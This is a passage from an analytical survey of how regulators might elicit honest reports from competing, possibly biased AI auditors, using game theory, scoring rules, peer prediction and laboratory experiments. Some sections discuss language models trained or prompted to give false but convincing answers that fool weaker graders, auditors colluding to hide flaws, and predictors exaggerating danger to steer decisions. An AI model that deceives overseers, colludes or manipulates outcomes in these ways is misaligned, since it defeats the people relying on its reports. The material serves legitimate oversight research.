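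Opposed interests do not guarantee full information if the providers ignore each other. In an example from the same paper, a judge starts with a probability of 2/3 that a defendant is guilty, and receives a utility of 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one. A prosecutor always prefers conviction, a defence attorney always prefers acquittal, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If each acts as though the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence attorney presents half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge hears both but still averages only 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. Auditors developed without considering a competing auditor might also leave a regulator without full information.

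Two developer-side auditors would not satisfy the condition. One could hide 65% of its "unsafe" signals while the other reported nothing, and neither would have a reason to change how it reports. The regulator's expected loss would stay at 0.70, and adding more developer-side auditors would not necessarily lower it.

### How often the condition holds

Collina and colleagues tested whether a combination of misaligned models can be closer to a user than any single model is. In one experiment, a language model with a fixed prompt stood in for the user and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. The same model then scored them again under 100 rephrasings of the prompt, which represented imperfect attempts at alignment. The best combination with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version's. In a similar experiment with film ratings, where the target was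 the average rating by real people, the reduction was about 75%. A simple average did worse there than the best single version, so allowing unequal weights matters.

They also compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of individual people. Weighted combinations of the models again matched people's answers more closely than the best single model did, and generally improved as more models became available.

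These experiments support the condition more than they support the theorem. They measure average error, whereas $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all actions and states. The ethical scenarios are also an easy case, because the "user" and the "misaligned" models were the same model with differently worded prompts. Errors from rewording a prompt are likely to scatter around the target, while developers that all profit from approval would err in the same direction.

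Collina and colleagues studied the providers' strategic behavior by computing equilibria in small games with at most six providers, in which the user picks one provider to consult. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. In a few cases she only matched that guarantee, but usually she did better, and in most cases adding a second provider already brought a significant gain. Collina and colleagues caution that the providers' equilibrium may be very hard to compute in realistic settings, and that the theory assumes the user draws the right conclusions from everything she is told.

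### One report for several audiences

An audit may have several readers who want different things from it, such as a regulator, an insurer and a customer. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users. It compares providers that can give each user a different model with providers that must offer everyone the same one, as with models anyone can download.

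When providers can personalise their models for each user, competition protects each user separately. This requires each provider's utility to be roughly a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility to be roughly a non-negative combination of the providers' parts that concern her. Every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned provider. If a user were doing worse than this, some provider would gain by offering her a better model, without changing what other users see.

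Anonymous models can fail under the same condition. Suppose two regulators each need to know which of 20 components of a system is faulty. Each gains 1 by naming the right component and 0.1 by leaving the system switched off, so without information both leave it off. One auditor wants the first regulator to find the fault but cares twice as much that the second leaves the system off. The other auditor has the same preferences with the regulators swapped. If both auditors must give the two regulators the same report, each prefers to reveal nothing, and the regulators get 0.1 each instead of 1. If they could report separately, each would tell the truth to the regulator it wants to find the fault.

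Collina and colleagues show that a stronger condition restores protection in the anonymous case. Every user is protected if each provider's utility is itself roughly a non-negative combination of the users' utilities and the provider can reveal all it knows. However, a new user's arrival can end this protection. In one of their examples, a provider tells its only user everything until a second user arrives whom it would rather keep uninformed. It then stops informing either of them, and the first user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee when a new one arrives.

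The stronger condition also fits real data less well. Its errors were about 30–40% larger than those of the weaker condition in a test on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The guarantee for anonymous models also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when every provider gives some group little weight. With a single provider, this factor ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000 for the worst-served group. Adding one or two providers reduced it by orders of magnitude.

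The follow-up paper also relaxes the earlier theorem's requirement that all providers have the same information. When their information differs, the guarantee covers only the information that every provider satisfying the condition has. If only the developer's auditor has seen the internal test logs, competition with a rival's auditor does not guarantee that the regulator will learn what the logs contain.

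### Hidden biases and collusion

A regulator may not know whether an auditor is mildly or extremely biased. Karakoç's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* studies two partly informed experts who don't disclose how biased they are. If the decision-maker is worried enough about extreme bias, consulting one expert can be better than consulting two.

A second opinion can do harm even when the regulator knows the auditors' biases. Suppose the danger is again a number between 0 and 1, and an auditor runs one test that the model fails with a probability equal to its danger. After an honest report from one auditor, the regulator's estimate is 1/3 or 2/3. A false report would move the estimate by 1/3, so an auditor that wants the estimate to be 0.15 too low does better to report honestly. If the regulator consulted two auditors and believed both, each report would move the estimate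 by only 1/4, and an auditor with the same bias would gain by lying. The regulator therefore can't rely on both to be honest, and does better to consult only one or to make clear which one it will listen to.

Competition under commitment depends less on knowing motives. In Collina and colleagues' theorem, the user has to know how each model behaves, but not the providers' utilities or the weights that combine them. A regulator could partly learn how AI auditors behave by testing them on models with known flaws.

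Opposition also fails to protect the regulator if the opponents collude. In the example with the misuse and accident scores, the developer and the rival would both prefer to the true scores a pair in which the misuse score is 0.02 too high and the accident score is 0.06 too low, so both could gain by colluding, even without paying each other. The convex-hull theorem covers only one provider changing its rule at a time, so its guarantee does not extend to a group that acts together.

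The regulator can tolerate some risk of collusion. If the rival's auditor finds 80% of demonstrable flaws but may have agreed to keep quiet about them, the regulator is still right to approve after hearing nothing, as long as the probability of such an agreement is below about 72%. But at 50%, the regulator's expected loss is 0.54, three times what it would be if the two auditors were certain to act independently.

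## Rules that reward honest reports

A regulator with *commitment* can decide in advance how it will use the auditors' reports, or what it will pay for them, and then keep to that decision. This lets it give an auditor that always wants approval a reason to report danger, whereas without commitment even 1,001 auditors could be useless to it.

### Rewarding auditors with the decision

Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008), in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, describe a rule that needs no payments. Each auditor reports its signal and names the decision it wants. The regulator normally follows the majority of the reported signals. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it instead picks one auditor at random. If that auditor's reported signal agrees with the majority, the regulator makes the decision the auditor asked for. Otherwise, the regulator decides by coin toss.

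Suppose there are $n$ auditors with an accuracy of 0.8, and all of them want approval whether or not the model is safe. Consider one with an "unsafe" signal, and assume that the others report honestly. If it reports "safe" instead, it wins approval when the other reports are tied, which happens with probability $\pi$. But it is then less likely to agree with the majority, because its own signal suggests that the others have also found danger. Let $D$ be the amount by which honesty raises its chance of agreeing. Agreement turns a coin toss into certain approval, so it is worth half an approval if the regulator scrutinises this auditor. Honesty is therefore a best reply if

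$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\cdot\frac{D}{2} \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi.$$

With three auditors, $\pi$ is 0.32 and $D$ is 0.16, so the regulator would have to use scrutiny 92% of the time. It would do better to refuse every model, which has an expected loss of 0.70. On larger panels, the chance of being scrutinised falls in proportion to $1/n$, but the chance of a tie falls much faster.

| Auditors | Scrutiny needed | Regulator's expected loss |
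|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 0.83 |
| 11 | 70% | 0.62 |
| 21 | 25% | 0.22 |
| 31 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 41 | 0.5% | below 0.01 |

More accurate signals have the same effect. With three auditors that are right 99% of the time, 11% is enough and the expected loss is 0.10. Gerardi and colleagues prove in general that the distortion shrinks towards zero as signals become very accurate or experts become numerous.

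The simple test of agreement fails if signals are weak. With an accuracy of 0.65, an auditor with an "unsafe" signal still thinks the model is probably safe, so it expects to agree with the majority more often by reporting "safe". For large panels, Gerardi and colleagues therefore vary the chance of the reward, a guarantee of the auditor's preferred decision, according to its report and the panel's finding. In this example, an auditor that reports "unsafe" would get the reward with probability 0.62 if the panel found danger and 0.78 if it did not. For a "safe" report, the probabilities would be 0.22 and 0.97. An auditor with an "unsafe" signal would then get the reward 71% of the time if it reported honestly and 64% if it lied.

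The regulator does not need to know what any auditor wants, because an auditor has no reason to misstate its wishes when the regulator may grant them. The regulator needs only a lower bound on the auditors' accuracy, and can scrutinise more often if in doubt. A coalition of fewer than half the auditors gains little if signals are accurate enough, because it can rarely change the majority.

The rule's main weakness is that the regulator must commit to sometimes approving a model that most of its auditors called unsafe, which it might find hard to defend in public. Gerardi and colleagues also warn that auditors may skip costly tests, as members of large voting panels may. If all the auditors want approval, they would prefer another equilibrium, in which everyone reports "safe".

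### Equilibria in which everyone agrees

*Motives and Implementation* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 1998) shows that such equilibria are hard to rule out, even when every expert wants the right decision. If three auditors vote and the other two will say "safe" regardless, the third cannot change the result and may as well say "safe" too. If they speak in turn, all may simply repeat the first. When the experts care only about the decision, every rule of this kind has an equilibrium that does no better than consulting a single expert. For auditors with an accuracy of 0.8 and even prior odds, that means a decision accuracy of 0.8 instead of the 0.896 that three could achieve.

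Under any rule with one round of reports, suppose all auditors but one give fixed answers whatever they find, chosen so that the last auditor's answer determines the decision. The last auditor reports its signal. If one of the others started using its own signal, the decision would depend on at most two signals. Two equally accurate signals are no better than one, because they either agree or cancel out, so no auditor gains by changing what it does.

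Glazer and Rubinstein then suppose that each expert also wants its own recommendation accepted. In an ordinary vote this makes conformity worse, since an expert that disagrees with the others is likely to have its recommendation rejected. Yet they prove that, with this added motive, there is a different rule whose only equilibrium outcome is the decision that all the signals together support, however the experts weigh the two motives. An audit organisation that wants regulators to follow its advice may therefore be easier to work with than one that does not care whether they do. But the result assumes that the experts also want the right decision, so it does not cover an auditor that serves the developer.

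Glazer and Rubinstein also object to rules that depend on occasional random decisions, because a random decision can go against the advice of nearly every expert. The same objection applies to the scrutiny rule.

### Auditors with separate evidence

Scrutiny works because the auditors examine the same thing. If one auditor tests only for misuse and another only for accidents, and the two risks are unrelated, the regulator cannot check either report against the other. Best and colleagues show that the regulator can still use one auditor's report to deter the other from misreporting.

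In their two-sender example, each part of the evidence is equally likely to be bad (−1), neutral (0) or good (+1). The regulator gains the sum of the two from approval. Each auditor gains the sum plus 3, so it always wants approval, and so a single auditor with all the evidence would be useless. With two auditors, the regulator can commit to refusing if the reported sum is negative, approving if it is 0, and approving with probability 1/3 if it is positive. If the true sum is −1, an auditor that overstates its finding by one step wins an approval worth 2. If the true sum is 0, overstating cuts the chance of an approval worth 3 from 1 to 1/3, an average loss of 2. The two cases are equally likely, so lying brings no gain. The regulator gains 0.15 on average, against 0 if it learned nothing and 0.44 if it knew everything. A more complicated rule raises this only to 0.16.

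For large panels with a shared bias, the best rule is to approve models whose total score lies in a middle range and refuse those whose score is suspiciously high. Suppose the total follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the regulator wants to approve anything above 0, and the auditors want to approve anything above −1. The best range then runs from about −0.5 to 2.0. Overstatement changes the decision only near the ends of this range. Near the bottom it gains an approval the auditors value slightly, and near the top it loses one they value highly. Totals near the top are less common, so the two effects balance. The regulator's average gain is 0.29, compared with 0.24 if it let the auditors decide and 0.40 if it knew the truth. Adding auditors does not raise the gain to 0.40, because the amount of evidence is fixed and each auditor holds a smaller share of it.

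When the auditors' biases differ, the best rule has the regulator give more weight to the less biased group and still refuse if both groups' reports are extremely favourable. Unlike the scrutiny rule, this rule requires the regulator to know those biases.

The regulator may not have to make the commitment itself. An intermediary could collect the reports, apply the rule and pass on only a recommendation. Best and colleagues show that the decision-maker would willingly follow a recommendation from the optimal rule of this kind. The arrangement fails if the regulator can see the original reports, because it would then want to approve the models with the highest scores.

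### Paying for accuracy

Money makes the problem simpler if the truth eventually comes out. A *proper scoring rule* pays an auditor for its stated probability in such a way that its expected payment is highest when it states what it believes. One example is the quadratic rule. Let $r$ be the reported probability that the model is unsafe, let $x$ be 1 if it turns out unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be the largest possible payment. The auditor receives $M[1-(x-r)^2]$. If it believes the probability is $p$, it expects

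$$M\left[1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2\right],$$

which is highest at $r = p$. After an "unsafe" signal, an auditor that reports 0.10 instead of its true 0.63 loses 0.29$M$ on average.

The truth may come out only if the regulator approves the model, which gives an auditor a reason to influence the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studies predictors that forecast what would happen after each possible action. Suppose an auditor thinks the chance of harm is 0.10 if the regulator approves a model and zero if it refuses. If the auditor reports this, the regulator approves and the auditor may be wrong. If the auditor instead reports a 0.30 chance of harm from approval, the regulator refuses, no harm follows, and the auditor gets full marks for predicting no harm after a refusal. An auditor paid only for accuracy would therefore exaggerate the danger, even with no stake in the model.

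Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive for a single predictor if the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that the decision-maker can remove it by giving every action some chance of being chosen. A regulator using this method would have to approve a few models it believed to be dangerous.

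Hudson proposes making two or more predictors compete. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. A predictor gains nothing by steering the regulator towards a more predictable outcome, because the others' scores rise as well. It can gain only by being more accurate than the others about the action the regulator takes.

When forecasts conflict, the regulator in the main version considers only the most favourable one for each action. If one auditor exaggerates the chance of harm as 0.30 and an honest one reports 0.10, the regulator uses 0.10 and approves, and the exaggerating auditor loses about 0.04$M$ on average. Hudson proves that under this rule honest forecasting is an equilibrium, and that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. In a simple simulated environment, training models on the zero-sum score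 improved both their accuracy and the decision-maker's results, and could remove manipulation the models had already learned.

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, so it shows how to get honest reports of shared knowledge but not how to combine different signals. It also assumes that the predictors care only about their scores. If one of them works for the developer, trusting the most favourable forecast is dangerous. The developer could get a model with a 0.63 chance of harm approved by having its predictor forecast 0.10, at a cost of 0.29$M$. Hudson shows that with two predictors, the regulator can average the forecasts instead, which limits what one predictor can achieve but does not remove the problem.

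### Paying for agreement when the truth stays hidden

The regulator may never learn whether a model was unsafe, but it can still pay auditors for their reports using *peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. This method pays an auditor according to how well its report predicts another auditor's report.

Suppose auditors A and B each have an accuracy of 0.8. If A's signal is "unsafe", the model is unsafe with probability 0.63, so B's signal is "unsafe" with probability 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.58. If A's signal is "safe", B's signal is "unsafe" with probability 0.26. The regulator converts A's report into one of these two forecasts of B's report and pays A by the quadratic rule. Suppose B is honest. With an "unsafe" signal, A expects 0.76$M$ from reporting it and 0.65$M$ from reporting "safe". With a "safe" signal, A expects 0.81$M$ from reporting it and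 0.71$M$ from reporting "unsafe". Honesty is A's best reply in both cases, but it earns A only 0.10$M$ more than lying. That is about a third of the gain when the regulator could base payment on whether the model was actually unsafe, because B's report is only weak evidence about the model.

This depends on B's honesty. If B always reports "safe", A earns most by doing the same. Both then receive 0.93$M$ every time, more than the 0.79$M$ that honest auditors average. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes this weakness and adds that peer prediction needs a statistical link between an auditor's signal and the report used to score that auditor. Without one, an auditor does at least as well by making the same report every time.

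A different score removes the extra profit from empty agreement. Let $A_s$ be the report of the auditor being paid, the source, and $A_t$ the colleague's report, the target. The source receives

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

which measures how much its report improves the prediction of the target's. If everyone always says "safe", anyone can predict the target without help, and the source earns nothing. Two honest auditors average 0.05 in natural-log units. The regulator has to base its predictions on how the auditors actually report, however. If it kept assuming that they were honest, unanimous "safe" reports would earn 0.18 each. Two auditors that both reversed all their reports would also earn as much as honest ones.

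Shared errors cause a more serious problem. Suppose both auditors use the same testing tool, which is still right 80% of the time but makes the same mistakes for both. Each auditor's average payment rises from 0.05 to 0.66, although the regulator learns no more from the two auditors than from one. They would earn slightly more, 0.69, by reporting some feature unrelated to safety that half of all models have and both auditors can see. An operator that wanted to maximise payments would therefore choose the tools its peers use, even outdated ones.

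### A test on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this score to language models. Several models, called participants, answer a question. A separate and often much weaker model, called the expert, calculates the probability of one participant's answer, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The change in log-probability is the score of the participant whose answer was shown. The expert has seen examples of both participants' earlier answers, so it can learn how they tend to respond. Each participant takes a turn as the one whose answer is predicted and as the one whose answer is shown.

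If all the models have the same prior beliefs, honesty is provably an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. If their prior beliefs differ within limits, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium as long as there are enough participants and experts from the same population.

The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and 37,079 questions from 85 fields. The researchers used the questions' known answers only to check the results. In the training experiment, they first used 50,000 false answers to train an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the model's lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge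 worked less well.

To test resistance to deception, Qiu and colleagues told some participants to give false but convincing answers. A language model that simply graded the answers was worse than chance at distinguishing honest participants from deceptive ones when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap widened, even beyond a factor of 100. The researchers reason that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself and has to rely on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer damages its prediction more. They saw the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback.

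The scores were much less reliable on single questions. Depending on the pairing of expert and participant, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to near zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In a test of how well scores predicted correct answers, the correlation was slightly negative with a 7-billion-parameter expert but positive with a judge of that size. A regulator would first have to test experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

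Whether the method rewards honesty also depends on how many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored above them. The method worked better with a smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion. If the developer controls half the auditors on a panel, peer prediction could therefore reward those that hide flaws.

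### Outside interests and AI auditors

All these payments have to outweigh what an auditor, or whoever controls it, gains by misreporting. Wüthrich, York and Parkes show that if the outside interest is a rational third party offering bribes, a large enough reward budget prevents all manipulation by making bribery too expensive. That budget may have to be very large. Suppose approval is worth $100 million to the developer, and the regulator relies on one auditor. If the truth comes out, the largest payment under the quadratic rule would have to be about $350 million to make a false report of 0.10 cost that much. Peer prediction with a second, honest auditor would need about $970 million.

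On a panel of 21 auditors that decides by majority, one report changes the decision about 0.2% of the time, so the developer would pay only about $200,000 for it. A maximum payment of about $700,000 per auditor would then be enough if the truth comes out. This saving applies when the developer tries to bribe a single auditor, but not when it can buy a majority or when the auditor's payoff depends on what it reports. Zero-sum scores would spare the regulator the expense, but each auditor would have to risk large losses, which ordinary audit fees do not involve.

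Rewarding an AI auditor poses a further difficulty because a model with fixed weights has no use for money. A reward can affect its reports only through training, or through an operator that earns the money and chooses the model and its instructions accordingly. The experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that training can work, but the regulator would need some of the control over training that the auditor's developer normally has. An operator would weigh the reward against its other interests. If the operator is the auditee's developer, the reward for honesty is small compared with the profits from approval, even if the scoring rule is perfectly designed.

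Hudson notes that if economic competition favours models with the best scores, models may also come to influence the outcomes they predict, even if nobody trains them to. If regulators judged each auditor on its own and kept hiring those with the most accurate records, they could end up with auditors that exaggerate danger to make outcomes easier to predict.

The scores may still help detect dishonest auditors even when they provide no incentive for honesty. Qiu and colleagues found that the scores could often distinguish honest models from deceptive ones when neither had been trained on the scores. A regulator could score auditors over many audits and investigate those with the lowest scores, provided that most of the other auditors were honest and did not all come from one operator.

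## What people do in laboratory experiments

Scoring rules and voting rules work as designed only if auditors recognise what serves their interests and act on it. Economists have tested that assumption on people, mostly students, who play advisers, voters and decision-makers for small sums. In most of the experiments on advice, the advisers know the truth exactly, everyone knows what each person stands to gain, and the messages are cheap talk. Advisers are often more honest than the theory predicts. Decision-makers correct for bias fairly well when they have one question to settle, but badly when they have to combine reports on two.

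### Honesty that costs money

The earliest experiments used Crawford and Sobel's setting, with one adviser and one question. Vespa and Wilson summarise the results in *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2015). Advisers with larger biases revealed less, as predicted, but they told the truth more often than the equilibrium predicts, and decision-makers believed them too readily. One reason for the advisers' truthfulness is that many people dislike lying. Gneezy found in 2005 that people were more reluctant to take money when they had to deceive someone to get it than when they could simply choose a similar division.

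Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025), in *Project selection with biased advice*, examined how such honesty responds to incentives when advisers compete for one budget. Each adviser has a project worth either $10 or some lower amount, and tells the decision-maker that it is "high" or "low". The decision-maker then accepts one project or rejects them all. If all are rejected, every adviser draws a new project. The decision-maker and the adviser whose project is accepted each receive its value, and the other advisers get nothing. A customer would be in a similar position when choosing one of several AI models, each vouched for by its own developer's auditor.

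An adviser with a poor project may do well to admit it, because a better one may come along. Suppose there are two advisers, and each project has a 0.9 chance of being a poor one worth $2. If the rival is honest, an adviser that admits to a poor project reaches another draw with probability 0.9 and then has an even chance of eventually winning $10, so it expects $4.50. If it lies, it wins with probability 0.95 but receives only $2, so it expects $1.90. In general, if $n$ advisers each have a poor project worth $l$ with probability $r$ and a good one worth $h$ otherwise, honesty is an equilibrium when

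$$l \;\le\; \frac{r^{\,n-1}}{1+r+\dots+r^{\,n-1}}\,h.$$

In the first experiment, 277 people at Florida State University each played one of six versions of the game once. The last column of the table shows how many reports on poor projects were honest, calculated from the published regression. The expected payoffs assume that the other advisers are honest.

| Chance of a poor project | Value of a poor project | Advisers | Expected payoff from honesty | Expected payoff from lying | Honest reports |
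|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $2.00 | 2 | $4.50 | $1.90 | 85% |
| 0.75 | $2.00 | 2 | $3.75 | $1.75 | 51% |
| 0.60 | $2.00 | 2 | $3.00 | $1.60 | 65% |
| 0.90 | $3.50 | 2 | $4.50 | $3.33 | 74% |
| 0.90 | $5.00 | 2 | $4.50 | $4.75 | 51% |
| 0.90 | $2.00 | 3 | $2.70 | $1.81 | 72% |

Only the fifth version rules out an honest equilibrium, yet half of the reports in it were honest. Lying earned just 25 cents more in that version, so even a slight dislike of lying would have been enough to keep an adviser honest. In the other versions, between 15% and 49% of the reports were lies, although honesty paid better if the rivals were honest. When a rival lies, the decision-maker is likely to accept the rival's project, which leaves the honest adviser with nothing. Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues asked participants what they expected of others. Advisers who expected their rivals to lie responded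 most sharply to the payoffs, while more trusting advisers told the truth more often and were less influenced by how much money it cost them.

In a second experiment, participants played the game ten times, with new partners each time. It involved 219 people according to the numbers listed for each treatment, although the text gives 154, which matches the number of advisers alone. Adding a third adviser clearly reduced honesty, and so did making good projects more common. Raising the value of a poor project had only a weak effect. Honesty also declined over the ten games, often as participants came to expect less of it from others. The single-game results may therefore overstate how honest an auditor would be when reporting on many systems.

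Repeated dealings with the same decision-maker can also change the kind of lie an adviser tells. According to Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) found that people who kept the same partners told fewer detectable lies and relied more on deniable ones. A regulator that checks an auditor's record for false statements could similarly push the auditor towards vague findings or tests it knows to be weak.

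### Exaggeration and second opinions

As before, the developer's auditor wants the regulator's estimate of danger to be 0.1 too low. If the true danger is 0.5, it might report 0.4. A regulator that expects this adds 0.1 and gets the right answer. But an auditor that expects the correction should report 0.3, and a regulator that expects that should add 0.2. In theory, this continues until only a coarse report is credible. In experiments, people seem to stop after a step or two, which leaves the decision-maker with much more information than a coarse report would.

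Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, ran games in which advisers spoke in turn. They varied the number of advisers, the size of their biases, and whether the biases pointed the same way. The advisers' behaviour fitted a simple strategy of naive exaggeration, which the decision-makers recognised and corrected for. The decision-makers learned more than the theory predicts, but they learned no more from two advisers than from one, even when the two had opposed interests.

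This result counts against Krishna and Morgan's theory, in which two opposed experts are more useful than one. Opposition may still discipline advisers, but a decision-maker who can already correct for the first adviser's exaggeration has little to gain from a second who knows the same facts. If the first adviser behaved as the theory assumes, the second would have more to reveal.

*Information transfer and aggregation in an uninformed committee* (Plott and Llewellyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which two experts with opposing biases helped a committee decide well. The committee's five members voted by majority on two public goods without knowing the facts that determined which decision each of them would prefer. The experts knew these facts and made recommendations, but could not vote. The experts did not tell the truth, yet the committee decided as if its members knew everything the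 experts knew, because the members knew the experts' biases and could infer the facts from the distorted advice. The experiment shows that false reports can be enough for a good decision, but it doesn't show that a single expert would have done worse.

### Reports on two questions

A second adviser has a clearer purpose in Battaglini's theory, because the decision-maker can rely on each adviser for the part of the decision it has no reason to lie about. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version on 492 students at National Taiwan University, each of whom played one of eight games for 50 rounds. The truth was either left or right, paired with either up or down, and all four pairs were equally likely. Two advisers who knew the true pair each recommended a pair to the decision-maker, who then chose one.

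The advisers had strong reasons to mislead. If the truth was left and up, the correct choice gave the decision-maker 50 points and each adviser 20. The first adviser would have received 50 from left and down, and the second 50 from right and up. But suppose the decision-maker listens to the first adviser only on left or right, and to the second only on up or down. If the second adviser honestly says "up", the first earns 20 points by saying "left" and nothing by saying "right", and so says "left". The second adviser is honest for the same reason.

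The table shows how often the decision-maker made the correct choice in the last 30 rounds. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Payoffs | Advisers | What an adviser could say | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty sometimes depends on the other adviser's honesty | 1 | Both parts | 39% |
| Honesty sometimes depends on the other adviser's honesty | 2 | Both parts | 48% |
| Honesty on one's own part always pays | 1 | Both parts | 45% |
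| Honesty on one's own part always pays | 2 | Both parts | 73% |
| Honesty sometimes depends on the other adviser's honesty | 2 | Own part only | 84% |

With a single adviser, the most informative equilibrium would have produced correct choices 50% of the time under either set of payoffs. The observed rates were 39% and 45%, so these advisers did not pass on more information than the theory allows. The design may explain the contrast with Minozzi and Woon. A decision-maker can subtract a predictable exaggeration from a number, but cannot recover the truth from "right and up" when the adviser might have said it in several situations. Audit reports limited to "safe" or "unsafe" have the same disadvantage.

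A second adviser helped most when honesty was an adviser's best choice regardless of what the other did. In the version where it was not, an adviser sometimes had reason to be honest only if it thought the other was at least 9/13 (about 69%) likely to be honest. In one such situation, the first adviser named the true pair only 26% of the time and its own favourite 47% of the time. Decision-makers made dishonesty less risky than it should have been, because when the two recommendations conflicted, they often failed to separate the part they should believe from the part they should ignore, and sometimes gave the first adviser what it wanted.

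Letting each adviser speak only about its own part solved most of this problem. The payoffs and the predicted outcome stayed the same, but the rate of correct choices rose from 48% to 84%. Decision-makers almost always followed the recommendations, and advisers became much more honest. This suggests that a regulator should limit each auditor's report to a narrow question on which the auditor has no reason to mislead.

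The arrangement worked less well in another version of the restricted game, in which Lai and colleagues ruled out the combination of right and down. If the first adviser said "right" and the second said "down", one of them had to be lying, but the decision-maker could not tell which. In theory, the advisers stay honest only if the decision-maker usually responds by choosing left and up, which neither message supports but which leaves any liar worse off. The participants did not respond this way. Messages, choice and truth all matched in only 50% of cases, compared with 84% when all four pairs were possible.

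### Failing to combine the answers

An auditor may have some bias on every question. Battaglini's construction still works in that case, but the decision-maker has to compare the advisers' answers to both questions. Vespa and Wilson tested whether 249 students in New York could do this. The truth was a point on each of two circles, marked in whole degrees, which gave 129,600 possible combinations. Two advisers saw both points and recommended a position on each circle. Everyone received $20 if the final choice matched their own ideal point and less the further away it was, down to $5. Each adviser's ideal point was about 60° from the truth, in a direction that everyone knew.

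In the simplest version, each adviser was unbiased on one circle and biased by 60° on the other. In the other two, both advisers were biased on both circles. Full revelation was an equilibrium in all three. The success measure in the table is 100% if the decision-maker always finds the truth and 0% if the choices are no closer to the truth than they would be without advice.

| First adviser's biases on the two circles | Second adviser's biases | Success | Best simple rule that treats the circles separately | Rule that combines the circles |
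|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 77% | not needed | not needed |
| −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | 57% | 75% | 81% |
| −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | 40% | 59% | 72% |

Most advisers exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, by roughly the full amount of the bias. In the simplest version, each adviser had a 60° bias on one circle, where they overstated by about 48° on average, and they hardly overstated on the other. The decision-maker could therefore follow whichever adviser was unbiased on each circle. About half of the participants did so, and nearly a quarter of all choices were exactly right.

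The third version requires more work. Suppose the truth is 100° on the first circle and 200° on the second. The first adviser exaggerates by 40° on each circle, recommending 60° and 240°, and the second by 20°, recommending 120° and 220°. On the first circle, the midpoint is 90°, which is too low because the first adviser exaggerated more. Both advisers exaggerate upwards on the second circle, so the 20° gap between their recommendations there is the difference between their exaggerations. The decision-maker should therefore move half of that gap, 10°, away from the first adviser's recommendation on the first circle, to 100°. On the second circle, the midpoint is 230°, which is too high by the advisers' average exaggeration. That average is half of the 60° gap on the first circle, or 30°, and subtracting it gives 200°.

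Decision-makers did not make this comparison. Their choices on one circle showed no response to the gap between the recommendations on the other. Within a circle, they were fairly sophisticated. When the advisers' biases pointed in opposite directions, most took an average weighted toward the less biased adviser. When the biases pointed in the same direction, just over half took the less exaggerated recommendation and reduced it further, often by about the size of the bias. The others averaged the two recommendations, which leaves most of the shared exaggeration in place.

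The table suggests that failing to combine the circles was only part of the problem. In the third version, participants would have lost 13 percentage points (72% against 59%) this way even if they had otherwise chosen as well as possible. They lost another 19 by using the separate rules badly. Some of this loss came from a mistake that is possible with circles but not with a risk score on an ordinary scale. When the advisers exaggerated a great deal in opposite directions, participants sometimes picked a point on the wrong side of the first circle (28% of cases in the third version).

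Vespa and Wilson tested whether a better display or more practice would help. Showing both dimensions as a single point on a plane made no important difference. In longer sessions, 24 participants made 15 further decisions instead of five. A few began to use information from the other circle for one of their choices, but none showed clear signs of using it for both.

The two experiments on Battaglini's theory gave different results on how much it matters that the questions match the advisers' interests. Lai and colleagues relabelled one game so that the first adviser had to reveal which diagonal of a square the truth lay on, instead of whether it lay on the left or right. Decision-makers did about as well as before, and just as well when each adviser could speak only about its own part. There were four possibilities, and they only had to find the one that fitted both statements. Vespa and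 Wilson's participants had to estimate the size of two exaggerations and correct for them, so the same change of perspective made the task much harder.

Plott and Llewellyn's committee also faced two issues and biased experts, yet it used the advice successfully. Its experts had directly opposing biases, which may have made the members' inference simpler. The committee also decided by a majority vote of five people, which can cancel some individual errors, while each of Vespa and Wilson's decision-makers chose alone.

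### Voting with an expert who may be biased

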